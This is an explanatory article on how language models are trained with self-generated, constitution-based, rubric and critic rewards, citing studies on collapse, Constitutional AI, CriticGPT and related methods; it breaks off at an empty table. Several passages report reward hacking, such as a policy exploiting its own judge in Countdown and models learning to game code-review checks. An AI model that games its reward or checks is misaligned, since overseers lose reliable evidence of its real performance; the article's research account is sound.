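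They then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples, across five intrinsic rewards. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The way a run failed depended on the reward:

- Rewarding the raw probability of the whole answer led to very brief answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.
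- Entropy rewards and the average log-probability led to repetition, because a model can raise its average confidence by repeating text it is sure about.
- Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using the average log-probability as the reward. They tracked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. On 22 problems, that answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only increased the model's confidence in it. The answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the sampled response with the highest reward was usually correct, so the model already favoured the right answer by that measure.

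Whether and when training collapses also depends heavily on the starting model. A base model from the Llama family collapsed by step 40 and one from the Qwen family by step 200. A Qwen model already trained on reasoning examples did not collapse during the run. He and colleagues suggest using the collapse point to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from training with an answer key, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the step at which the reward's accuracy, measured against the answer key, falls below 1%.

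### Programs that get shorter

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a critical test of confidence rewards by a team that included two Intuitor researchers. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems, comparing four confidence rewards with rewards from running test cases. They left out majority voting because two correct programs can look completely different.

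With the confidence rewards, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, and the density of words associated with reasoning fell by more than half. When the reward came from test cases, answers stayed at about 5,300 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, the best confidence run peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, above the 15.4% that test-based training reached by step 100. It then declined, and the self-certainty run fell to 9.3% by step 200. Some runs failed in the opposite way, as answers grew to about 8,100 tokens, close to the limit.

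Jin and colleagues also found a reason why self-certainty becomes less useful as a training signal. In the model trained on test cases, correct programs tended to have higher certainty than incorrect ones, which made certainty a somewhat useful guide to correctness. Training on self-certainty raised certainty for both and narrowed the gap.

Sharpening can also remove correct answers that the model used to find occasionally. In the run whose reward measured the gap between the two most likely tokens, the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105.

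A KL penalty slowed the decline but did not prevent it, though its coefficient was only 0.005. With a reward of 0 or 1, a penalty that small would let the odds of the favoured answer grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, even if the reference model were fixed.

Qwen3-4B is an exception. With self-certainty as the reward, it reached 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% for test-based training, and self-certainty kept its lead until the run ended at step 105. On a newer version of the benchmark, the two methods were about equal, at 26%. Jin and colleagues suggest that larger models can use confidence rewards without severe collapse. But their 7-billion-parameter model declined much like the smallest one, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

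### Why more problems can make collapse likelier

The sharpening theorem applies to one problem at a time. It doesn't explain why a collapsing model sometimes gives the same answer to every question, or why the size of the training set matters. In experiments by He and colleagues, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, but runs on 512 or more did not.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes both effects to the weights that problems share. In Ding's simplified model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first answer on problem $i$ are

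$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects every problem, like a general leaning towards one answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of $v$'s influence. Each $u_i$ receives about $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ receives signal from every problem. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each one, so a small accidental leaning in $v$ has more time to grow. With three samples per vote, the leaning grows as long as the model's probability for its preferred answer to each problem is typically below about 79%.

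Ding derives a critical number of problems, above which the shared leaning wins:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\, G}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the accidental leaning, and $G$ is larger when the starting model is less certain. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter.

In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold was about 540 problems. The majority answer was initially right on 80% of problems. Accuracy stayed near 80% below the threshold but fell to 50% above it, because every problem ended up with the same answer. The sharpening theorem implies that accuracy would stay at 80%, as it would have if each problem had been sharpened separately, but the shared leaning breaks the theorem's assumption that the majority answer never changes.

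Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare sums of digits. A version built so that shared leanings cancel out never collapsed, and adding a shared leaning back made it collapse. This supports the mechanism, but Ding did not test a pretrained language model. Predictions based on the network before reinforcement learning were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, so developers can't yet use the formula to work out how many problems are safe.

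### Small datasets and wrong majorities

He and colleagues defend a narrower role for intrinsic rewards, based on the stability of training on small datasets. They trained the model by majority vote on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 test, without the answers, which is the use that gave TTRL its name. Accuracy rose on those problems and on AIME 2024, and the run did not collapse. They attribute this stability to how little a few dozen problems change the model overall. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057.

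Jin and colleagues' results on code are less encouraging. When they trained directly on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the decline still occurred, but later. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on those problems fell from 16% to 10%.

He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became more confident in these wrong answers, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose. They also trained separately on each of six problems whose highest-reward answers were mostly wrong, and two other problems went from wrong to right. Both had also improved when the model was trained on them directly, so it already leaned towards the right answers there. These gains can't have come from learning correct solutions to the training problems.

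### Random rewards and what counts as a gain

Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards can raise the scores of some models. A random reward contains no information about correctness, and on average it favours no answer over another because the positive and negative advantages cancel out. The improvement must therefore come from side effects of the training procedure or from abilities the model already had. Some of it may come from learning the expected output format. He and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that attributes the early gains from intrinsic rewards to this kind of learning.

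A higher score than the starting model's is therefore weak evidence that a self-reward works. A fairer test compares it with random rewards in the same training setup, preferably on several model families. Jin and colleagues did this with two models. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, random rewards led to 15.2% on LiveCodeBench, the best confidence reward to 14.5%, and rewards from test cases to 18.5%. Random rewards also beat all four confidence rewards on AIME 2024. On the 7-billion-parameter model, random and confidence rewards gave similar results. Confidence rewards thus added little or nothing over random rewards on either model. The comparison did not include Qwen3-4B, where self-certainty had its best result, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the reward.

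### Selective feedback

Some researchers accept that training on plain self-certainty collapses and try to use the signal more carefully. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B and saw validation accuracy drop from 73.4% to zero between steps 30 and 80, while self-certainty rose. They suspect that averaging self-certainty causes the problem, because a few very certain passages can hide uncertain ones.

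The SIF method sorts the tokens of an answer by certainty and computes averages for ten windows of the ranking, from the most certain tokens to the least. One answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other answers to the same question, and 0 otherwise. SIF leaves out answers too short to compare this way and skips any question on which all the remaining answers get the same reward.

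The table shows average accuracy (%) on 12 math and science benchmarks. The SIF figures are from the end of training. The figures for Intuitor, TTRL and the answer key are from the checkpoint with the best validation score, which gives those methods an advantage.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | TTRL | SIF | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
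| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF keeps its gains for longer than Intuitor. Between the middle and the end of training Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on the training problems fell by 4 percentage points with SIF and by 44 with Intuitor. The answers that SIF kept were also 2 to 5 points more accurate than the full set, so its comparisons carry some information about correctness.

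SIF's advantage over the answer key on both Qwen models is harder to explain, because an answer key identifies correct answers far more reliably than any measure of confidence. Some of the advantage probably comes from other parts of the procedure, such as which answers it leaves out. Lu and colleagues found that neither a minimum length nor random filtering alone could reproduce the result. A run with random rewards would help to separate these effects, but their main comparison does not include one.

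### What the 2026 guarantees cover

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* appears to answer the sceptics with a proof that repeated self-reward succeeds even from a poor starting point. The proof measures the starting model by $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that answer always has a probability of 20%, $\kappa_0$ is 5. When these probabilities are low, $\kappa_0$ is large, and a single round of training on too few samples can fail.

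The main theorem covers $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each. It limits the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\right)$$

The constant $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The $\kappa_0$ term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so even a model that starts out uncertain becomes confident.

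The top answer in this theorem is whichever answer the model ranks first. The bound does not depend on whether that answer is correct, so a model that becomes almost certain of a wrong answer counts as a success. The theorem is therefore close to the one He and colleagues prove, with a more favourable interpretation.

The proof also covers only the log-probability reward. The paper presents its result as explaining why Yuan and colleagues' method worked, but that method's reward came from a prompted judge scoring answers on a written scale. A prompted judge can score an unlikely answer above a likely one, which a log-probability reward never does. The guarantees therefore don't apply to that method. The sceptics' theorem doesn't either, and He and colleagues explicitly exclude such methods from their analysis.

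### A prompted judgement that did not collapse

He and colleagues did test one prompted judgement, using the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, which Simonds and colleagues had also used. The model wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether it was correct, and that verdict was the reward. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles. Both models did much better when the reward was their own verdict than when it was the average log-probability.

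Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues interpret as the policy trying to exploit the judge. Accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate rose throughout. An instruction-trained version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% and worked with both judging prompts they tried, while the base version worked with only one.

He and colleagues classify this as an external reward because arithmetic determines whether a solution is right. But the verdict still came from the model in training, so it is self-reward in the same sense as Simonds and colleagues' method. The sharpening argument is strong against rewards that only measure confidence or agreement, but weaker when the judge makes a new calculation, such as adding up the numbers in a proposed solution, because the result can contradict the answer the model rated as likely. How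 much this helps depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one, and in Countdown that difference is unusually large.

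## The case for written principles that a model applies

Somebody has to write the prompt that a judge model works from. Supporters of written principles want people to write down the standard and a model to apply it to each answer. Human judgement then enters training through a short text that anyone can read and edit, instead of many thousands of separate comparisons.

In the best-known version, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and tried to make it harmless without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles for each of the method's two stages and called the collection a constitution.

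### Critique and revision

In the first stage, the model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. The model then follows a pre-written instruction, based on one of the principles, to identify anything harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal in its response. It writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Following another instruction, it rewrites the response to remove the harmful content, this time advising against the idea and warning of legal trouble.

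Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. This training data doesn't include the critiques or principles, so the new model learns to give the revised kind of answer immediately, without the further instructions the old model needed.

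This stage also prepares the model for reinforcement learning. A model trained only to be helpful rarely declines a request and explains why, so reinforcement learning would have few such responses to reward.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions were usually less harmful than the original answers. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. The result is therefore weak evidence for the value of written criticism itself. Other researchers train critics specifically to write it.

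### Comparisons and reinforcement learning

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model then receives the conversation, one principle, and the answers labelled A and B. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that is less harmful and more like what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The researchers rescale the probabilities that the feedback model gives to "A" and "B" so that they sum to one.

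Suppose response A explains how to get into the wifi, response B declines, and the rescaled probabilities are 10% for A and 90% for B. These probabilities become the label for training a preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss on this label is lowest when B scores $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ points more than A.

Bai and colleagues also let the feedback model reason in writing before it chose, but it then tended to be almost certain of its choice. A 99% label corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points between the two responses' scores, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the gap at about 0.4 points.

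The preference model trained on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and the rest of the method followed ordinary RLHF. The constitution replaced the human labels for harm but not those for helpfulness.

### How well it worked

Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in open-ended conversations and rated those trained on AI feedback as clearly more harmless, and not much less helpful, than those trained on human labels for both qualities. The critique-and-revision stage was not enough by itself, because the model it produced was more harmful than the one trained on human labels.

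The comparison somewhat favoured the new method. The researchers told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels came from an earlier project whose instructions had probably rewarded evasion, so part of the gap reflects a change in what the company wanted. This also supports the method, because developers can adapt a constitution to the new standard by rewriting a few sentences, whereas they would have to collect the labels again.

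### AI labels against human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) isolated the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones, which Bai and colleagues had not done. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the general name for RLHF with a model in place of the human labellers. The team trained small PaLM 2 models on preferences either from people or from a much larger PaLM 2 model, and people judged the results.

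| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback in the table is statistically significant. On prompts meant to test harmlessness, people rated 88% of answers harmless after training with AI feedback, 76% after training with human feedback and 64% before either kind of training.

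Lee and colleagues also tried a form of self-reward for helpful dialogue, in which the starting policy and the judge were the same model. The judge gave a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward was the probability-weighted average of the scores, rescaled. People preferred the trained model to the starting one 66% of the time.

These results come from 2023 models on tasks that ordinary readers can judge, so they show that a model can stand in for crowdworkers, but not that it can grade work crowdworkers couldn't. Giving the labeller detailed instructions like those for human annotators improved its agreement with people on only some of the tasks, whereas asking it to reason before choosing helped consistently.

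### A checklist for every prompt

A general principle about harm cannot settle whether a medical answer gives the right dose. Rubric rewards deal with this by giving each prompt its own list of weighted criteria. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. If the only criterion is "matches the answer key", this becomes an ordinary outside check.

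*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The full calculated amount is 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq to avoid correcting the acidosis too fast. The table uses six criteria, slightly simplified from the paper's rubric, with the numerical weights from its experiments. Answer A calculates the full amount and recommends all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

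| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Notes how severe the acidosis is | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Covers the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.43** | **0.57** |

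Training would favour B. Without the last criterion, A would score 0.54 and B 0.46, so training would favour the answer with the dangerous dose. Some rubrics instead give faults a negative weight. In the version that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, an answer that avoids the fault earns the absolute value of that weight, which has the same effect.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They compared grading by rubric with grading by a single overall score from 1 to 10. Some runs also used a reference answer, which went to the judge in single-score runs and to the model writing the rubrics in rubric runs. The figures are HealthBench scores in percent.

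| Reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single overall score | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Rubric | 32.0 | 35.9 |

The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 with one. The increase from 23.9 to 35.9 therefore overstates the rubric's effect, because part of it came from the reference. Rubrics written by people scored 34.8, about the same as model-written rubrics with a reference.

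HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it may favour a model trained on them. A better check is GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. On these questions, training on science rubrics beat training on a single score by up to 7% in relative terms, a much smaller advantage than on HealthBench.

The best results came from having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score, which left the weighting of each criterion to the judge. Gunjal and colleagues describe the formula's fixed weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

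Researchers have since applied rubric rewards well beyond medicine. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) lists creative writing, long documents, open-ended questions and complex instructions. The judging can be cheap, at about $12 for a small training run on 402 prompts in *Autorubric* (2026). But experts had written an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt, or about 3,000 in all, so the human contribution was no longer a short text.

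### Kimi K2's self-critique reward

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, combined written standards with self-reward in its model Kimi K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model answers prompts that have no outside check, such as requests for creative writing. The same model, acting as critic, then ranks the answers by comparing them in pairs. It learned how to judge answers from preference data before reinforcement learning began.

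The critic uses three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics describe the general character Moonshot wants, such as clear, relevant answers without flattery. Prescriptive rubrics forbid specific tricks for impressing a judge, such as opening with praise for the question or explaining why the response is good. Moonshot's staff also write rubrics for particular kinds of request.

Moonshot trains the critic alongside the policy, using the policy's latest attempts at problems whose solutions can be checked without the critic. If two solutions to a maths problem reach different answers, the answer key shows which one the critic should prefer. The company argues that a critic that gets better at these judgements will also get better at judging essays.

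It is uncertain how well a critic's training on mathematics transfers to judging writing. Checking mathematics should help it notice faulty reasoning in an essay, but an answer key contains no information about tone or taste. The Kimi K2 report credits the whole framework with improvements in areas including creative writing, but its account of the method doesn't compare the updated critic with a frozen one. In July 2025 Kimi K2 ranked first among open models on a public leaderboard based on blind human votes, though many other parts of its training could explain that.

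### Principles and model grading in 2026

In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, the model being trained learns the principles too. OpenAI fine-tunes a reasoning model on examples in which relevant parts of its safety policies are quoted before the answer, so that the model can recall them without seeing them in the prompt. During reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policies scores the answers. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the model being trained learns only from revised answers and scores.

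Laboratories' published principles have also grown longer. In January 2026 Anthropic released a new constitution of about 23,000 words for its Claude models. The company says Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses, so it still serves as a grading standard. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec.

DeepSeek has moved towards using models as graders. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's R1 report gave reward hacking as the reason for avoiding language models as judges. In reward hacking, a model raises its reward without doing better at the intended task. DeepSeek released V4 with a technical report in April 2026 (ChinaTalk, *DeepSeek V4*). According to Fireworks AI's *What DeepSeek V4 Says About Training Platforms*, V4's training no longer uses a conventional reward model for tasks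 that are hard to check. Instead, the model being trained acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and answering together. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, adds that this reduces the need for large-scale human annotation but still requires evaluation data based on rubrics.

### Whose standard the policy learns

Critics of this approach object that words such as "harmful" and "wise" mean whatever the judge takes them to mean. If the principles are vague, the policy learns the judge's tendencies, and the published text describes the standard but doesn't set it.

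Several of the results above support this. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores, although many of their principles were so similar that this is a weak test. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels showing the judge how important each criterion was, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the labels did not seem to help. According to its report, Moonshot allows the critic to weigh most rubrics against the critic's "internal priors". *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's scores can also carry traits that no rubric mentions.

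Defenders can answer that vague principles should be made more specific. When Gunjal and colleagues used one generic list for every prompt, the policy did worse than with a separate rubric for each. Specific rubrics also made judges of every size more likely to prefer answers approved by medical practitioners over altered versions, and the smallest judges improved the most. The text of the rubric therefore matters, not only the judge's habits. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check anything that can be compared with a known target, such as a time or the letter of a multiple-choice option, and leaves the judge only the criteria that require an understanding of language.

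Bai and colleagues argue that developers "cannot avoid choosing some set of principles", even if the principles stay implicit. Tens of thousands of human labels also contain a standard, but nobody can read it. Faults are easier to trace when the standard is written down. When Bai and colleagues trained their models for too long, the models became harsh and added stock reassurances to their answers. The researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, and the behaviour seemed to improve. Moonshot similarly warns in its report that Kimi K2 may sound too certain because its rubrics discourage hedging and favour a single clear answer.

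Writing specific criteria for every prompt takes expert time, so developers often have a model write them as well. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 155,000 criteria for their medical dataset, far more than people could check closely. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written rubrics on questions that the available evidence cannot answer. In one case, the sources contain no trials on preventing an infection and give no probability of prevention, so the honest response is to say that the evidence provides no such figure. A rubric that gives a point for stating a probability would reward an invented one, even if the judge applied every criterion correctly.

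## The case for a separate critic that writes criticism

A rubric lists in advance what a good answer should contain, so it can miss faults that its writer did not foresee. A critic reads one answer and writes what is wrong with it. If the critic writes that a program crashes on empty input, the policy has a specific fault to fix, which a score alone would not give it. A person can also check the comment by running the program on that input, even if they would not have found the fault themselves.

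All this depends on the comment being true and important. In Constitutional AI, large models revised their answers almost as well without a written critique, but nobody had trained those models to criticise. Other researchers have trained critics, so they had to decide what counts as a good critique and who should judge it.

### Critiques of summaries, and flaws a model leaves out

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models on human-written critiques. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a model described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, although "Minecraft Steve" appears in the text. The critique was that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary included this.

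The researchers asked people to find flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight model-written critiques. People with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. To check whether people were just accepting false criticism, the researchers also used summaries in which the writers had planted a flaw. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so most of the extra criticism was valid. On summaries written by the model, help lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Reward models learn from ratings like these, so critiques could change a reward even if the policy never reads them.

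Saunders and colleagues also tried to measure what a model can detect but does not state. They had a model answer a question twice and picked the better answer in two ways:

- The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the answer with the lower estimate wins.
- The model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how serious and valid the criticism is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

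If a model's own estimate picks better answers than its critiques do, the model has information about quality that it has not put into words. This was the case for summaries, where the gap did not shrink in larger models, and for a logic puzzle. For addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better. A gap does not prove that the model is leaving out a specific flaw. The researchers note that the model might, for example, recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor. Still, the gap shows a limit of the approach, since a critic can only help with problems it can put into words.

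### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train critics on a harder task, finding bugs in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) calls the result CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then compared critiques of the altered program. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their ratings and used PPO to train the critic to raise the predicted rating.

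The inserted bugs made the ratings more reliable because a contractor who knows where the bug is can tell whether a critique found it. Contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when the code was unaltered, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors and more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. But they wrote fewer comments than the model and sometimes did not know the software libraries involved, so the comparison is with typical paid reviewers, not the best ones.

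CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, much more often than people did but less often than ChatGPT. Critics that reported more problems caught more real bugs but also made more false claims. The researchers could adjust this balance by sampling 28 critiques, scoring them with the reward model and adding a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus selected longer critiques, which contained more real bugs and more false claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training.

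People who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer false claims, mostly because people deleted comments. This is probably the best evidence for the idea that a person can check criticism they could not have written.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a second contractor agreed that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

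McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data and therefore a better policy. This is the step that matters most here, but because of the cost, they did not train a policy to test it. They also warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own into the labels.

OpenAI has since put code critics to everyday use. Trębacz (2025), one of the CriticGPT researchers, reported in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a model reviews every code change submitted inside the company and that over 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews are positive. The reviews work much better when the model can see the whole codebase instead of only the change. The reviewer and the writer are now the same Codex model, so they may miss the same errors. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that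 models may learn to game its checks.

### Rewarding a critic for the right verdict

Human ratings of critiques are expensive because somebody has to read each critique and decide whether it is true. A cheaper method is to have the critic end with a score or verdict and compare that with an existing label.

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses written critiques to improve a reward model. Its method, Critic-RM, starts from human comparisons between answers. A language model writes several critiques of each answer and gives a score with each critique. If people preferred answer A to answer B, a pair of critiques that gives A an 8 and B a 5 can stay in the data, while a pair that gives A a 5 and B an 8 is discarded. The model then trains on two tasks, writing critiques like those kept and predicting a reward from an answer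 and its critique. Training focuses on writing critiques at first and gradually shifts to predicting rewards.

Written criticism can be useful even when the optimiser receives only a number. Critic-RM was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate at predicting preferences than standard reward models and prompted judges. It needed no stronger model to write the critiques and no labels beyond those an ordinary reward model uses. The critiques also helped models correct faulty reasoning, raising their accuracy by 2.5% to 3.2%.

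This method uses people's comparisons to check only a critique's score, so a critique can reach the right score for a wrong reason and still pass the filter. The labels therefore train the critic to identify the better answer, but only indirectly to give correct reasons for its choice.

### Rewarding a critic for a better revision

The other common reward depends on what happens when the policy follows the critique. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train critics of code, in a method called CTRL. The writer and the critic both start as the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and only the critic changes. One update goes as follows:

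1. The writer produces a program for a programming problem.
2. The critic writes several critiques of that program. Each contains an analysis, suggested changes and a verdict on whether the program is correct.
3. The writer revises the program once under each critique.
4. A set of tests runs on every revision, which scores 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO turns the scores into advantages and updates the critic.

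Each critique gets the advantage of the revision it led to. If two of five revisions pass, the critiques that led to them get +1.22 and the other three get −0.82. If the original program was already correct, critiques that lead the writer to break it get a lower advantage than those that lead to no change.

This is a noisy way to judge a critique, because the writer may botch the revision after good advice or fix the program by luck after bad advice. Xie and colleagues found that a value network, of the kind PPO uses, could not reliably estimate how good a critique was, so they compared critiques of the same program with each other. They also first fine-tuned the critic on critiques written with access to the test results, which the critic doesn't see when it is in use.

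The table shows the share of CodeContests problems, in percent, that the Qwen writer solved with different critics. Without any revision it solved 7.88%.

| Critic | After one revision | After five revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen model | 8.36 | 9.21 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 12.48 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 16.24 |

Nearly two thirds of the critic's improvement from reinforcement learning came from breaking fewer programs. After fine-tuning alone, one round of criticism fixed 3.52% of programs and broke 3.03%. After reinforcement learning, it fixed 4.73% and broke 0.85%.

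The results outside CodeContests are weaker. On LiveCodeBench, five rounds of CTRL criticism raised the Qwen writer's success rate from 30.5% to 33.4%, and on a set of easier problems the gain was about one point. CTRL's critic also raised the success rate of the stronger GPT-4o on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5%, which suggests that a critic can help a stronger model. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic than with the trained one.

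CTRL uses test results to train a critic that gives advice, so it still needs an outside check during training. The weights of the model that writes the programs don't change, and its programs improve only when the critic comments on them.

### Why a frozen critic goes stale

As the policy learns, its mistakes change. An agent (a model that acts over many steps) may at first issue commands that its environment rejects, and later fail because it overlooks one condition in a long task. A critic trained on the early failures may keep giving advice that is accurate but less useful because the policy already follows it, or may miss the subtler faults that now matter.

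Li, Jiang and colleagues looked for this drift in *No More Stale Feedback* (January 2026). They collected failed attempts from early, middle and late in a training run and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each. In online shopping and search tasks, the typical causes shifted clearly from one stage to the next. They also shifted in household and science tasks, but with more overlap between stages.

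Their method, ECHO, updates policy and critic in the same run. The policy attempts a task and receives a score. The critic sees the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques, and the policy tries again under each. The policy's reward is the score of the new attempt. The critic's reward is a measure of how much the score rose, from $s_o$ to $s_r$ on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$r_c = \ln\left(\frac{1 - s_o + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}\right)$$

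The logarithm gives extra weight to gains near the top of the scale. An improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 earns a reward of 0.11, while one from 0.8 to 0.9 earns 0.41. However, GRPO compares critiques of the same attempt, so that attempt's score, $s_o$, is the same for the whole group and cancels out. Within a group, the logarithm therefore only changes the spacing between the rewards for the new attempts. If three new attempts score 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the step from 0.8 to 1 adds more reward than the step from 0.5 to 0.8, whereas with plain subtraction it would add less. Removing the logarithm lowered the smaller model's results by about 3 points on shopping and 4 on science.

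The table compares three ways of training Qwen3-4B, with benchmark scores out of 100.

| Training | Shopping | Household | Science | Search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
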